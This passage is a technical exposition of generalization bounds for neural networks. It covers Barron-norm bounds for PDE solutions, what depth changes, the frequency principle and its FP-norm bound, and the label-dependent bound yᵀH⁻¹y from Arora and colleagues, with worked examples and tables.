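Another option is to use a weaker norm, such as the spectral Barron norm with smoothness s below 1, which is finite for a single hinge even though Barron's C is infinite. *Sharp uniform approximation for spectral Barron functions by deep neural networks* (2025) treats deep networks and classes with small s. These classes can contain many rough functions, but networks can still approximate these functions at a rate that doesn't deteriorate sharply as the dimension d grows.

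### Solutions of differential equations

When the target is the solution of a differential equation, one can sometimes bound its norm before training, because the equation determines the target. Consider

−Δu + u = f

on the cube [0, 1]^d, where Δu is the sum of the second derivatives of u in each coordinate and the slope of u across every face of the cube is zero. Suppose the known function f is a sum of products of cosines,

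f(x) = Σ c_k cos(πk₁x₁) ⋯ cos(πk_d x_d),

where each k is a list of d whole numbers. Applying −Δ + 1 to one of these products multiplies it by 1 + π²|k|². The solution u is therefore the same sum with each c_k divided by 1 + π²|k|².

This division is what keeps the norm small. Each product of cosines is an average of plane waves whose frequencies have absolute entries that sum to π‖k‖₁. The second Fourier moment of u is then at most the sum of

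|c_k| π²‖k‖₁² / (1 + π²|k|²),

and each term is at most d|c_k|, because ‖k‖₁² ≤ d|k|². At the corner x = 0 the slope of u is zero and its value is at most Σ|c_k|. Putting these into the inequality for the Barron norm gives

γ(u) ≤ (4d + 1) Σ |c_k|.

The right side contains only the known function f. High frequencies in f do not make the bound worse, since solving the equation shrinks them by the same factor by which the norm weights them. With d = 10 and Σ|c_k| = 1, the norm of u is at most 41. If u lies between 0 and 1, about 1.7 billion exact values of u are enough to guarantee a risk of 0.01. A grid with ten points along each side of the cube has ten billion points.

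The answer changes when the equation fixes the values of u on the boundary. Wojtowytsch (2026), in *Elliptic Regularity Theory in Barron Spaces*, studies −Δu = f with prescribed boundary values g on a rectangle in the plane. Even with f = 0 and a single hinge as boundary data, u generally has infinite norm. The half-plane y > 0 with boundary values σ(x) shows why. Near the kink, the slope of u in the y direction is

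(1/π) ln(1/r)

plus a bounded term, where r is the distance from the kink. The slope grows without limit as r goes to zero, and a function of finite Barron norm has bounded slope.

The logarithmic term grows very slowly, though, and is only 4.4 a millionth of a unit from the kink. Wojtowytsch proves that some function with the same boundary values is within a constant times ε of u everywhere and has a norm of order ln(1/ε) times the norm of the data. The logarithm is 6.9 for ε = 0.001 and 13.8 for ε = 0.000001. If we take this function as the reference in the penalized bound and let ε shrink like n^(−1/4), the rate is n^(−1/2) ln n even though u has infinite norm, compared with n^(−1/4) for the jump.

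The results that Wojtowytsch cites are weaker for equations on the whole space with coefficients that vary from place to place. For these equations, the norm of the approximating function can grow like exp(C ln²(1/ε)), slightly faster than any power of 1/ε.

Exact values of u are usually not available for training, so the deep Ritz method trains the network on the equation itself. Among all functions with the required boundary values, the solution of −Δu = f has the smallest energy, which is the integral of ½|∇u|² − fu. The method estimates this energy from random points, adds a penalty for errors on the boundary and minimizes the total over the network's weights.

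For f = 0 on a rectangle, Wojtowytsch proves an a priori bound for a two-layer network of width m that uses weight decay. With a suitable boundary penalty, far more than m² random points and a large enough m, the squared error of the global minimizer, counting errors in the slope, is at most of order

(‖g‖² + 1) (ln m) / √m,

where ‖g‖ is the Barron norm of the boundary data. Since m has to stay below the square root of the number of points, the error falls roughly like the fourth root of that number. The boundary penalty is the cause of the slow rate. At any finite penalty level, a function with slightly wrong boundary values can have lower energy than the true solution.

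The user of the method chooses g, so the norm in this bound is not hidden in the way it is for image data. On a rectangle, the norm is finite exactly when g is continuous and the total change in its slope along each of the four sides is finite. The theorem doesn't specify how the constant in the bound depends on the rectangle, so the bound can rank two sets of boundary data but cannot guarantee that the error is below a particular value.

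### What a second hidden layer changes

The narrow pyramid has infinite norm for two-layer networks, but in d dimensions a network with two hidden layers represents it exactly with 2d + 1 units. The first layer computes σ(x_i) and σ(−x_i) for each coordinate, which add up to |x_i|. The single unit in the second layer applies a hinge to 1 − 2|x₁| − … − 2|x_d|. The path norm is 4d + 1, or 9 in the plane. Ongie and colleagues make the same point with the ordinary pyramid on the whole space. In most earlier comparisons of depth, a shallow network could make up for the missing layer with more units, but here no number of units is enough if the norm has to stay bounded.

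The distance from the origin, |x|, is an average of hinge functions over all directions, multiplied by about √(2πd). If weights are measured by Euclidean length, its norm is about 25 for d = 100. E and Wojtowytsch use |x| to separate two classes that lie on concentric spheres. If the radii are 1 and 2, the function 2|x| − 3 equals −1 on the inner sphere and +1 on the outer one, and its norm is at most about 53. For classes that alternate over three spheres of radii 1, 2 and 3, they suggest a network whose first hidden layer only has to compute |x|. The function 1 − 2·| |x| − 2 | then separates the classes, and its path norm is about 109. Their general bound for a two-layer network grows exponentially with d.

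An a priori bound for deep networks doesn't automatically reward this kind of structure. E, Ma and Wang (2019), in *A Priori Estimates of the Population Risk for Residual Networks*, consider networks in which each layer adds its output to a running total. They penalize a weighted path norm that multiplies the cost of a path by 3 for every ReLU on it. For L layers of width m, the squared error of the penalized minimizer is at most

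16γ²/(Lm) + a term of order γ √(ln(d)/n),

where γ is the same Barron norm as for two-layer networks. Depth appears only in the product Lm, so an extra layer counts for exactly as much as extra width. For the narrow pyramid this bound is infinite. The constants are also larger than before. With d = 784 and γ = 1, the bound reaches 0.01 at about 16 billion samples.

The limitation comes from the choice of reference network, which gains nothing from depth because each path through it passes through only one ReLU. For the pyramid, we can instead use the exact network with two hidden layers, which has a weighted path norm of 36d + 3 when written in residual form. The rest of the argument then holds with no approximation error, and the error is at most of order d √(ln(d)/n), even though the pyramid's two-layer norm is infinite. The relevant norm of a target is thus the smallest weighted path norm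 of any residual network that represents it, which has no general formula.

Depth helps less with parity. For two bits a and b, the product ab equals |a + b| − 1, so a binary tree of such steps computes the product of k bits in log₂ k levels. Each level multiplies the path norm by 4 and adds 1, so the total is about 1.3k². The deeper network needs far fewer units in its last layers, but the two-layer norm is also at most of order k².

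Huang, Rosasco and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Sparse Compositional Functions with Norm-Constrained Neural Networks*, treat such trees in general. Their targets are compositions of simple functions in L levels, where each function takes only a few inputs from the level below. They measure a network by K, the product over its layers of the square root of the sum of squared weights (with a correction for constant terms), and ask how large K must be to reach a given accuracy when the width is unlimited. The exponent in their answer depends on the number of inputs to each simple function and on the number of levels, but not on the total number of inputs.

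For a binary tree whose functions have bounded slope, their theorem gives an error of order K^(−1/(6L)). The table compares this error with the one from their theorem for a general function of bounded slope with the same number of inputs. The last two columns give the factor by which K must grow to halve the error.

| Inputs | Levels | Factor for K, general function | Factor for K, binary tree |
|---|---|---|---|
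| 16 | 4 | 2^89 | 2^24 |
| 1,024 | 10 | 2^11,777 | 2^60 |

Structure in the target greatly improves the guarantee, but even the smaller tree needs about 17 million (2^24) times as many samples to halve its error. Huang and colleagues argue that the class is broad because every function that a Turing machine can compute efficiently has a sparse compositional form. That form can have many levels, however, and for a binary tree with a thousand levels the exponent would be 1/6,000.

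## A frequency-weighted norm for wide networks trained by gradient descent

E and colleagues proved their bound for networks trained with a path-norm penalty, but in their experiments the networks without a penalty generalized about as well. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Explicitizing an Implicit Bias of the Frequency Principle in Two-layer Neural Networks*, proved a bound that needs no penalty, for a simplified model of a very wide network trained by gradient descent. The bound depends on the target's FP-norm, which weights high frequencies more than low ones. FP stands for frequency principle, the observation that networks tend to fit the low frequencies of a target first.

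### Low frequencies first

Frequencies ξ in this work count cycles per unit of length, so a wave is cos(2πξ·x), and Barron's ω equals 2πξ.

Rahaman and coauthors trained a ReLU network on a sum of ten sine waves with frequencies 5, 10, …, 50, equal amplitudes and random phases. The network fitted the low frequencies first, as *Lecture notes on Physics Informed Neural Networks, Neural Operators, and their applications* (2026) describes. *Linear Frequency Principle Model to Understand the Absence of Overfitting* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2021) shows the same effect for the target sin(x) + sin(5x), where the network captured sin(x) before sin(5x).

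The usual way to observe this is to take the Fourier transform of the error f − f\* at successive stages of training. *Neural Spectral Bias and Conformal Correlators I* (2026) reports that the low-frequency part of the error shrinks much faster than the high-frequency part, which often remains after the loss has stopped improving. The effect is weaker for ReLU networks than for networks with smooth activations, because each ReLU unit can produce a kink.

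### A linear model of training

Let u = f − f\* be the error. In the kernel regime the weights barely move, so f depends on them almost linearly, and gradient descent with small steps changes the error according to

du(x)/dt = − Σ_i K(x, x_i) u(x_i).

The kernel K compares how the network's output at x and its output at x_i respond to small changes in the weights. For a hidden unit aσ(w·x + b), let z = w·x + b and z' = w·x' + b, and let H be the step function, which is 1 for positive arguments and 0 otherwise. Then K(x, x') is the average over hidden units of

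σ(z)σ(z') + a² H(z)H(z') + a² H(z)H(z') (x·x').

The first term comes from training the output weight a, the second from training b, and the third from training w.

The size of a hinge's Fourier transform falls like 1/ξ², and that of a step like 1/|ξ|. The kernel contains products of two hinges or two steps, which gives 1/ξ⁴ and 1/ξ². In d dimensions each unit varies only along the direction of w, and the random directions spread its contribution over a sphere of radius |ξ|, whose area grows like |ξ|^(d−1). Dividing by this area gives the linear model of Zhang, Xu and colleagues:

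dû(ξ)/dt = − r(ξ) û_data(ξ), with r(ξ) = A/|ξ|^(d+3) + B/|ξ|^(d+1).

Here A is the average of |w|² + a² over the initial weights, and B is 4π² times the average of |w|²a². The function û_data is the Fourier transform of the error at the training inputs only, Σ_i u(x_i) e^(−2πiξ·x_i).

If the data covered the whole space evenly, û_data would be proportional to û, and the error at each frequency would decay exponentially at a rate proportional to r(ξ). In one dimension, doubling the frequency would slow learning 16-fold when the first term dominates and 4-fold when the second does. In ten dimensions, the factor would be at least 2^11, or about 2,000. *Mathematical analysis of one-layer neural network with fixed biases* (2026) finds the 1/ξ⁴ scaling in a one-dimensional network. After N steps of size ε, the network has learned frequencies up to about (εN)^(1/4), so doubling that range takes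 16 times as many steps.

With finitely many samples, the frequencies interact. For example, at 20 evenly spaced points in [0, 1), a sine wave of frequency 21 has the same values as one of frequency 1, so no training method can distinguish them. Wang and Gu (2026), in *General Frequency Principle for Linear Approximation Classes*, study models that train only the coefficients of fixed functions. They split the change in the error at one frequency into a damping term and a contribution from all the other frequencies. They prove that the lower of two frequencies converges faster under certain conditions, but stress that this does not always happen.

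### The terms left out

The linear model assumes that training is in the kernel regime and that the hidden units' kinks are spread over a wide range. As a further approximation, Zhang, Xu and colleagues split the effect of training w into a part along w and a part perpendicular to w, and dropped the perpendicular part because it is hard to check numerically.

Luo, Ma and colleagues (2020) derived the missing part in *On the exact computation of linear frequency principle dynamics and its generalization*. They draw b from a normal distribution with a large standard deviation s, and their formula has a relative error of order 1/s². The exponents d + 3 and d + 1 stay the same, but A and B change because the two papers parametrize b differently. With tanh instead of ReLU, the rate decays exponentially with frequency. Training w adds a term with derivatives in ξ, which couples neighbouring frequencies.

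Luo and colleagues then discard this term from their analysis of generalization because they find it too complicated. The simplified model predicts their trained networks well, but those networks have one or two inputs. The discarded part of the kernel equals the second part multiplied by x·x'. For inputs uniform on [−1, 1]^100, |x|² averages about 33, so when x' = x the discarded part is about 33 times as large as the second part. The experiments do not show whether the simplified model is accurate in high dimension.

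### The limit of training

The bound rests on a fact about where training ends. We take inputs in [0, 1]^d and treat functions as periodic, so the frequencies are lists k of d whole numbers. The FP-norm is defined by

‖f‖² = Σ_k |f̂(k)|² / r(k).

A frequency that the network learns slowly has a small r(k) and therefore a large weight in the norm. If the network computes the zero function at the start, training converges to the function with the smallest FP-norm among all those that fit the training data exactly. Zhang, Xu and colleagues meet this condition with an initialization in which the contributions of the hidden units cancel.

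To prove this, we write the linear model as

df̂(k)/dt = r(k) Σ_i (y_i − f(x_i)) e^(−2πik·x_i).

Since f̂ starts at zero, at every later time

f̂(k) = r(k) Σ_i c_i e^(−2πik·x_i),

where c_i is the error at x_i accumulated over training. So the network can reach only an n-dimensional set of functions. The errors at the training points obey a linear equation with a positive definite matrix (as long as the inputs are distinct), so they go to zero, and the limit f_∞ fits the data.

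Let h be any other function that fits the data. The inner product that belongs to the FP-norm multiplies the Fourier coefficients of two functions and divides by r(k). In the inner product of f_∞ with h − f_∞, the factor r(k) cancels, and what remains is

Σ_i c_i (h(x_i) − f_∞(x_i)) = 0,

because both functions fit the data. The two are therefore perpendicular, and by Pythagoras

‖h‖² = ‖f_∞‖² + ‖h − f_∞‖².

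So no other fit has a norm as small as that of f_∞.

If the labels have no noise, the target f\* fits the data, so taking h = f\* gives ‖f_∞‖ ≤ ‖f\*‖. This bound on the learned function's norm holds even though the target's norm is unknown during training and no penalty enforces it. The inequality takes the place of the comparison to a reference network in the proof by E and colleagues. The Pythagorean theorem also gives ‖f_∞ − f\*‖ ≤ ‖f\*‖, which is useful below.

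The formula for f̂ also shows that f_∞ is a weighted sum of copies of one fixed function, each centred at a training input. So the FP-norm is a kernel norm, and the linear model is a kernel method.

If the network does not start at zero, the same proof shows that training finds the function closest to the initial one among those that fit the training data. A network that already fits the data at the start therefore does not change, even if it generalizes badly.

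In one dimension, when the 1/ξ² term dominates, the norm is proportional to the square root of ∫ f'(x)² dx, and the minimum-norm function connects the data points by straight lines. When the 1/ξ⁴ term dominates, f'' replaces f' in the integral, and the minimum-norm function is a smooth cubic spline.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues tested this on 12 data points. In the first run they drew a from [−0.1, 0.1] and w from [−0.25, 0.25], so the 1/ξ⁴ term is larger at frequencies below about 3. The trained network was smooth. With 500 hidden units it was close to the model's solution, and with 16,000 the two were almost identical. In the second run they drew both weights from [−2, 2], so the 1/ξ² term is larger at frequencies above about 0.2. The trained network was nearly piecewise linear, again matching the model. The model also matched a network trained on the four points of the XOR problem in the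 plane. These are good tests of the linear model for one or two inputs, and they show that the size of the initial weights affects which function training finds.

### From the norm to a bound

The Rademacher complexity of the functions with FP-norm at most Q is easy to bound. For random signs s_i, the sum Σ_i s_i f(x_i) is a sum over k of f̂(k) times the transform of the signs at k. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality it is at most Q times the square root of

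Σ_k r(k) |Σ_i s_i e^(−2πik·x_i)|².

The expected value of each squared sum of signs is n. With S = Σ_k r(k), the complexity is therefore at most

Q √(S/n).

The width does not appear, since the model describes an infinitely wide network. As f_∞ lies in the class with Q = ‖f\*‖ and has zero training error, Zhang, Xu and colleagues conclude that with probability at least 1 − δ its mean squared error is at most

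‖f\*‖ √S (2 + 4√(2 ln(4/δ))) / √n.

Luo and colleagues state the same theorem, but its norm should be squared. Multiplying the target by 10 also multiplies the minimum-norm fit by 10 and its squared error by 100, but it multiplies the right side of the inequality by only 10. The inequality therefore fails if the target is scaled up enough. The mistake comes from the proof, which uses the complexity of the functions where it needs the complexity of their squared errors.

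The repair is short. The error e = f_∞ − f\* has norm at most ‖f\*‖, so its absolute value never exceeds ‖f\*‖√S. On that range the square changes at most 2‖f\*‖√S times as fast as e. Applying the Rademacher theorem to e² gives

mean of (f_∞(x) − f\*(x))² ≤ ‖f\*‖² S (4 + √(2 ln(2/δ))) / √n.

The 2021 version by Zhang, Luo and colleagues also contains the squared norm, with different constants. The rate is n^(−1/2), as in the bound for penalized networks.

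### A sine wave with twenty samples

Let f\*(x) = sin(2πvx) on [0, 1] and r(k) = 1/k², so each frequency has weight |k| inside the norm and the constant term has weight zero. The sine has two nonzero Fourier coefficients, at k = ±v, each of size 1/2, so ‖f\*‖² = 2 × v² × 1/4 and the norm is v/√2. The sum S is 2(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …) = π²/3.

Because the constant term is free, the printed theorem has a slightly different form here:

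(max |f\*| + 2‖f\*‖√S) (2 + 4√(2 ln(4/δ))) / √n.

For n = 20 and v = 1, the 2/√n part alone is about 1.6, and the whole expression is about 12.6 when δ = 0.01. A network that always outputs 0 has a mean squared error of 0.5, so the bound is vacuous. The bound can still be used to rank the targets, because it grows with v.

In one dimension the same norm gives a far better bound if we skip the Rademacher step. Suppose the inputs are evenly spaced. The error e is zero at every sample point, and between two such zeros a distance 1/n apart, the integral of e² is at most 1/(πn)² times the integral of e'². The norm controls the second integral, since ∫ e'² = 4π²‖e‖² ≤ 4π²‖f\*‖². Together these give

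mean of e² ≤ 4‖f\*‖²/n² = 2v²/n².

The table compares the two bounds with the exact error of the minimum-norm fit, which here is the piecewise linear function through the 20 points.

| Frequency v | FP-norm | Printed bound, 2/√n part | Bound from the gaps | Exact error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.71 | 1.6 | 0.005 | 0.00004 |
| 5 | 3.5 | 6.2 | 0.125 | 0.023 |
| 9 | 6.4 | 10.8 | 0.405 | 0.19 |

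The bound from the gaps is below 0.5 for every v up to 9. At v = 10 it equals 0.5, and 20 samples no longer determine the frequency. So in this example a small target norm does explain good generalization, and the Rademacher step makes the general bound useless. In d dimensions, known results on interpolation from well-spread points give an error of order n^(−(d+1)/d) for noiseless targets of finite FP-norm, with constants that depend on d.

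The case v = 21 shows why the target's norm has to be small. Its 20 labels are the same as for v = 1, so training returns nearly the same function, a wave of frequency 1 with 99.2% of the full amplitude plus small components at frequencies 19, 21, 39 and so on. This function approximates the v = 1 target very closely but is useless for v = 21.

### The experiment with sine waves

Zhang, Xu and colleagues trained a network with 5,000 hidden units on 20 uniform samples of sin(2πvx) until the mean squared training error fell below 10^(−6), and tested it on 500 points. The test loss and the FP-norm of the target both rose with v. Luo and colleagues report the test loss again, but not the norm, and point out that 20 samples are enough to determine the frequency.

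In the 2019 paper, the formula for the norm in this experiment multiplies |f̂(k)|² by r(k) instead of dividing by it. With r(k) = 1/k², that formula would give 1/(√2 v), which falls as v grows. Both papers define the norm by dividing by r(k), and Luo and colleagues state that the norm increases with the frequency, so the multiplication looks like a misprint.

The experiment is weak evidence for this particular norm. Barron's C and the Barron norm also increase with v, and so does the error of linear interpolation, which uses no network. Any method that interpolates smoothly would probably give a similar curve.

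The network in this experiment was probably not in the kernel regime either. Its Xavier normal initialization usually gives each weight a variance of 2/5001, so the squares of the a_k and w_k sum to about 4 at the start. To fit the samples for v = 1, the network's slope must go from about 6 to −6 and back, a total change of nearly 25. The slope can change by at most Σ|a_k||w_k|, which is at most half the sum of squares, so the sum of squares must grow from 4 to at least 49. Higher frequencies require more growth. The weights therefore did not stay close to their initial values, and the FP-norm computed from the initial weights does not describe this training run. The network was also trained with Adam instead of plain gradient descent.

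### Parity and random labels

Both papers use the bound to explain two failures of generalization. The first is that networks learn parities badly. A parity of d bits is a product of d sine waves of frequency 1/4, so its frequency vectors have length √d/4, compared with 1/4 for a function of a single bit. With d = 10, the linear model's rate is lower for the parity than for a single bit by a factor of at least 10^5.5, or about 300,000. With d = 100, the product splits into 2^100 waves, each with a coefficient of 2^(−100), but the FP-norm weights high frequencies so heavily that the parity's norm is still at least about 4 × 10^35 times that of a single bit. The parity's Barron norm, by contrast, is at most of order d².

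The theorem gives only an upper bound on the error, so it cannot explain a failure to learn, but Hsu's lower bound for parities on an unknown subset of the bits can. That bound applies to the linear model because the linear model is a kernel method.

Zhang, Luo and colleagues tested a three-layer network on the parity of ten bits. It reached 100% training accuracy but only 38% test accuracy, below the 50% expected from random guessing. A preference for low frequencies could plausibly explain this. Flipping any one bit flips the parity, so all the nearest neighbours of a test input have the opposite label, and a smooth fit to them will tend to give the wrong answer.

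The same paper reports that a small convolutional network reached 68% test accuracy on CIFAR-10, and that low frequencies dominate the labels along the first principal component of the images. That is one direction in an input space with thousands of dimensions. The FP-norm sums contributions from all directions, weighted by |k|^(d+1), so this measurement hardly constrains it.

The second failure occurs in the random-label experiment. Zhang, Xu and colleagues argue that random labels contain strong high frequencies, so any function that matches both the training and the test data has a large norm. The theorem does not cover this case, since it assumes a fixed target of finite norm that generates the labels without noise. But the norm of the fit does behave as they describe. For n evenly spaced points in one dimension with random ±1 labels and r(k) = 1/k², the piecewise linear fit has a norm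 of about 0.23n (4.5 for 20 points and 225 for 1,000). With labels from sin(2πx), the norm never exceeds 0.71, however many points there are.

### One neuron has an infinite norm

At high frequencies the 1/|ξ|^(d+1) term of the rate dominates, so the squared FP-norm behaves like the sum of |k|^(d+1) |f̂(k)|². Multiplying a Fourier coefficient by |k| corresponds to taking a derivative, so a finite FP-norm requires about (d+1)/2 derivatives with finite mean square. That is one derivative for d = 1 and about fifty for d = 100.

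A single ReLU unit does not have that many. To keep the function periodic, take f\*(x) = |x₁ − 1/2|, which is 2σ(x₁ − 1/2) minus a linear function. Its Fourier coefficients are 1/(π²j²) at the frequencies (j, 0, …, 0) with j odd, and zero at all others except the constant. With r(k) = |k|^(−(d+1)), the squared norm is

(2/π⁴) (1 + 3^(d−3) + 5^(d−3) + 7^(d−3) + …).

For d = 1 this sum is finite. For d = 2 the terms are 1, 1/3, 1/5 and so on, which add up to infinity, and for larger d the sum diverges faster. Changing the function away from the crease cannot make the sum finite, because the function would still lack smoothness at the crease. The table gives the norm when we keep only frequencies up to a cutoff.

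| Dimension d | Cutoff 10 | Cutoff 100 | No cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.25 | infinite |
| 10 | 340 | 3.6 million | infinite |

In two dimensions the divergence is too slow to matter much in practice, but in ten the norm is already useless at modest accuracy. The kernel norm of a neuron, whose Barron norm is 1, was also infinite when only the output weights were trained. Training b as well reduces the required smoothness only from about (d+3)/2 derivatives to (d+1)/2.

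By the same calculation, a finite-width network with a crease inside the cube has an infinite FP-norm when d ≥ 2, no matter how well it fits the data. The creases average out into a function smooth enough to have a finite norm only in the limit of infinite width, and the theorem bounds the error of this limiting function.

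## A bound computed from the training labels

The FP-norm bound depends on the target's norm, which is unknown. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Optimization and Generalization for Overparameterized Two-Layer Neural Networks* (Arora, Du and colleagues, 2019) proves a similar bound that replaces this norm with a number computed from the training inputs and labels. Computing the bound requires the data but no trained network, so it is neither a priori nor a posteriori. Since it changes with the labels, the random-label experiment doesn't rule it out.

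### The matrix H

The network is f(x) = (1/√m) Σ a_k σ(w_k·x), with inputs of Euclidean length 1 and labels between −1 and 1. The output weights a_k are fixed random signs. The input weights w_k start as small normal random numbers, and gradient descent trains them to minimize half the sum of squared errors.

A step that improves the fit at x_i also moves the output at x_j if the two inputs point in similar directions and activate the same units. The n × n matrix H measures this with the part of the kernel that comes from training w:

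H_ij = (x_i·x_j) × (probability that a random unit is active at both inputs) = cos θ (π − θ)/(2π),

where θ is the angle between x_i and x_j. Every diagonal entry is 1/2, and H is invertible as long as no two inputs are parallel.

The quantity in the bound is V = yᵀH⁻¹y, where y is the vector of n labels. To compute V, we solve Hc = y for c and add up the products y_i c_i. For two inputs, V is 2/(1/2 + H₁₂) when both labels are 1, and 2/(1/2 − H₁₂) when they are 1 and −1.

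| Angle between the inputs | V, equal labels | V, opposite labels |
|---|---|---|
| 90° | 4 | 4 |
| 30° | 2.3 | 14 |
| 10° | 2.1 | 57 |
| 1° | 2.0 | 701 |

When the two inputs are 90° apart, they have no influence on each other, so V is the same for equal and opposite labels. When they are 1° apart, opposite labels force the output to change steeply over a short distance, and V is about 350 times as large as for equal labels. With three inputs on a circle at 0°, 10° and 20°, V is 2.2 when all labels are 1, and 144 when the middle label is flipped.

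### The theorem and its proof

The loss function has to lie between 0 and 1, be zero for an exact prediction and change no faster than the prediction does. If the network is wide enough, the initial weights are small enough and training runs long enough, then with probability at least 1 − δ the expected loss on new data is at most

√(2V/n) + a term of order √(ln(n/(λ₀δ))/n),

where λ₀ is a lower bound on the smallest eigenvalue of H. For labels ±1 the same expression bounds the classification error.

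The first step of the proof is to compute how far the weights move. In the kernel regime, the output depends almost linearly on their total displacement. Let z_i be the vector of derivatives of f(x_i) with respect to all input weights, so that z_i·z_j is close to H_ij. Gradient descent moves the weights by a combination c_1 z_1 + … + c_n z_n. The initial output is nearly zero, so fitting the labels requires Hc = y. The squared length of the displacement is then cᵀHc, which equals V.

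The second step bounds the Rademacher complexity of all networks whose weights lie within a distance B of the starting point. Apart from the fixed contribution of the initial weights, the match between such a network and random signs s_i is 1/n times the inner product of the displacement with Σ s_i z_i, which is at most B/n times the length of that sum. The expected squared length is the sum of the diagonal entries of H, which is n/2, so the complexity is at most B/√(2n). The bound in the Rademacher theorem includes twice this complexity, which gives √(2V/n) when B = √V. Because V depends on the sample, Arora and colleagues apply the argument to B = 1, 2, 3 and so on simultaneously.

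The width cancels because each weight moves less in a wider network, and the total distance stays at √V. Width matters only for the accuracy of the linear approximation, but the theory assumes a very large width. In the theorem on training speed, the sufficient width grows like n⁸ once we include the effect of small initial weights. Ignoring constants, that is 10³² hidden units for 10,000 images.

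### Training speed

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues had noticed that networks take longer to fit random labels than true ones. The matrix H explains why. Let v_i be its eigenvectors, λ_i the eigenvalues and η the step size. After k steps, the sum of squared training errors is close to

Σ_i (1 − ηλ_i)^(2k) (v_i·y)².

The part of the labels along v_i is therefore fitted at a rate set by λ_i. V is Σ_i (v_i·y)²/λ_i, so labels that lie mostly along eigenvectors with large eigenvalues are fast to fit and also have a small V. For two inputs 10° apart, the eigenvalues are 0.965 and 0.035. Equal labels lie along the first eigenvector and opposite labels along the second, so opposite labels take about 28 times as many steps to fit.

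Arora and colleagues checked this on the first two classes of MNIST and of CIFAR-10, using 10,000 training and 2,000 test images from each dataset. They trained networks with 10,000 hidden units by full-batch gradient descent. The eigenvalues of H fell quickly. The true labels lay mostly along the top eigenvectors, while random labels were spread almost evenly over all of them. Training was extremely slow on artificial labels that followed the eigenvector with the smallest eigenvalue.

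### True and random labels

In a second experiment, they replaced a growing portion of the training and test labels with random ones and compared √(2V/n) with the test error. The two rose together, and the paper describes the measure as almost matching the trend of the error. It plots the results as curves but doesn't list the values.

For random ±1 labels, the average of V is Σ 1/λ_i. The eigenvalues sum to n/2, so this average is at least 2n, and V = 2n makes the measure √(2V/n) equal to 2, twice the largest possible loss. If only a fraction p of the labels is random, the average of V is at least about 2np(2 − p). The measure then reaches 1 at p = 0.13, which makes the bound vacuous even though fewer than 7% of the labels are wrong and a perfect classifier would disagree with fewer than 7% of the test labels. So V can rank data sets by difficulty, but with even modest label noise it does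 not indicate the size of the error.

### From the labels to the norm of the target

Suppose the labels come without noise from a target f\* whose norm ‖f\*‖, for the kernel K behind H, is finite. The function Σ c_i K(x, x_i) with c = H⁻¹y fits all the labels, and its squared norm is cᵀHc = V. It is the minimum-norm interpolant, so, as with the FP-norm, its norm is at most that of the target:

V ≤ ‖f\*‖².

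Putting this into the theorem gives an a priori bound with leading term ‖f\*‖√(2/n). The label-based bound is never worse, because V is a lower bound on the squared norm of the target.

Adding an input never lowers V, because the new interpolant still fits the old labels. Wenzel, Tokmak and Fiedler (2026), in *Reliable sampling-based RKHS norm estimation via superconvergence*, use the fact that V stays below a fixed limit as we add inputs exactly when the target has a finite kernel norm. But no finite sample gives an upper limit on the norm by itself, because the target could have a narrow spike between the samples.

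Two methods get around this by assuming that the target is somewhat smoother than a finite norm requires. The gap between ‖f\*‖² and V then shrinks like a power of the spacing h between inputs. The first method computes V on finer and finer grids, fits the curve A − Bh^β to the values and takes A as the estimate of ‖f\*‖². The second is meant to give an upper bound, and adds up all the future increases in V as a geometric series. The table shows results for one-dimensional functions on [−1, 1], with at most 513 points. All three kernels are Matérn kernels, and the roughest is exp(−|x − x'|).

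| Function | Kernel | True norm | First method | Second method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| \|x\| | roughest | 1.5275 | 1.5275 | 1.5276 |
| \|x\| | smoother | infinite | | |
| sin(2πx) | roughest | 4.4988 | 4.4986 | 4.4987 |
| sin(2πx) | smoother | 21.19 | 21.19 | 21.29 |
| sin(2πx) | smoothest | 64.69 | 64.73 | 65.03 |

The estimates are very accurate. The paper describes the second method as always giving an upper bound, but for sin(2πx) with the roughest kernel its value is slightly too low. The norm of this sine wave varies by a factor of 14 between kernels, so a norm is large or small only relative to a kernel. Both methods need exact labels and a dense grid of inputs, which limits them to a few dimensions. For photographs, V is only a lower bound on the squared norm.

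Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2021), in *What can linearized neural networks actually say about generalization?*, also note that the norm is hard to estimate because it depends on the smallest eigenvalues of the kernel. They use a lower bound that takes less computation and doesn't require estimating those eigenvalues. For ±1 labels, its sample version is V ≥ n²/(yᵀHy), which needs no matrix inversion.

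### When the norm is infinite

The label-based bound can still go to zero when ‖f\*‖ is infinite, as long as V grows more slowly than n. For example, a single hidden unit has infinite kernel norm in high dimension. When it is the target, standard results on interpolation from well-spread inputs give V of order n^((d−3)/(d−1)), so the bound shrinks like n^(−1/(d−1)). In ten dimensions, halving the bound takes about 500 times as many samples.

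The bound is worse for targets with a jump. Suppose n inputs are spread evenly over a half circle and labelled −1 on the left and 1 on the right. The two inputs next to the boundary are an angle π/n apart and have opposite labels, so V is at least about 4n. This makes √(2V/n) at least about 2.8 at every sample size, even though copying the label of the nearest training input is almost always right. In higher dimensions, if neighbouring inputs are an angle θ apart, about nθ of them lie next to the boundary and each adds something of order 1/θ to V, so the total is again proportional to n. For classification, the bound improves with more data only if there is a gap between the classes.

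### Targets that the theorem covers

Arora and colleagues prove that V has an upper limit that doesn't depend on n for targets α(β·x)^p, where p is 1 or an even number:

√V ≤ 3p |α| ‖β‖^p.

The proof expands the entries of H in powers of x_i·x_j. Only the first power and the even powers appear, so the theorem leaves out cubes and higher odd powers. It also covers sums of the targets it allows, because √V of a sum is at most the sum of the terms' √V values. The covered targets include linear and quadratic functions, two-layer networks with activation z^p for even p, and smooth functions of β·x such as a cosine or z·arctan(z/2).

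For the first three rows, the table uses the slightly sharper constants from the proof, with ‖β‖ = 1. The last column gives the sample size at which √(2V/n) is at most 0.1.

| Target | Upper limit on V | Samples |
|---|---|---|
| β·x | 4 | 800 |
| (β·x)² | 6.3 | 1,300 |
| (β·x)⁴ | 57 | 11,000 |
| (cos(10β·x) − 1)/2 | 2.7 × 10¹⁰ | 5 × 10¹² |

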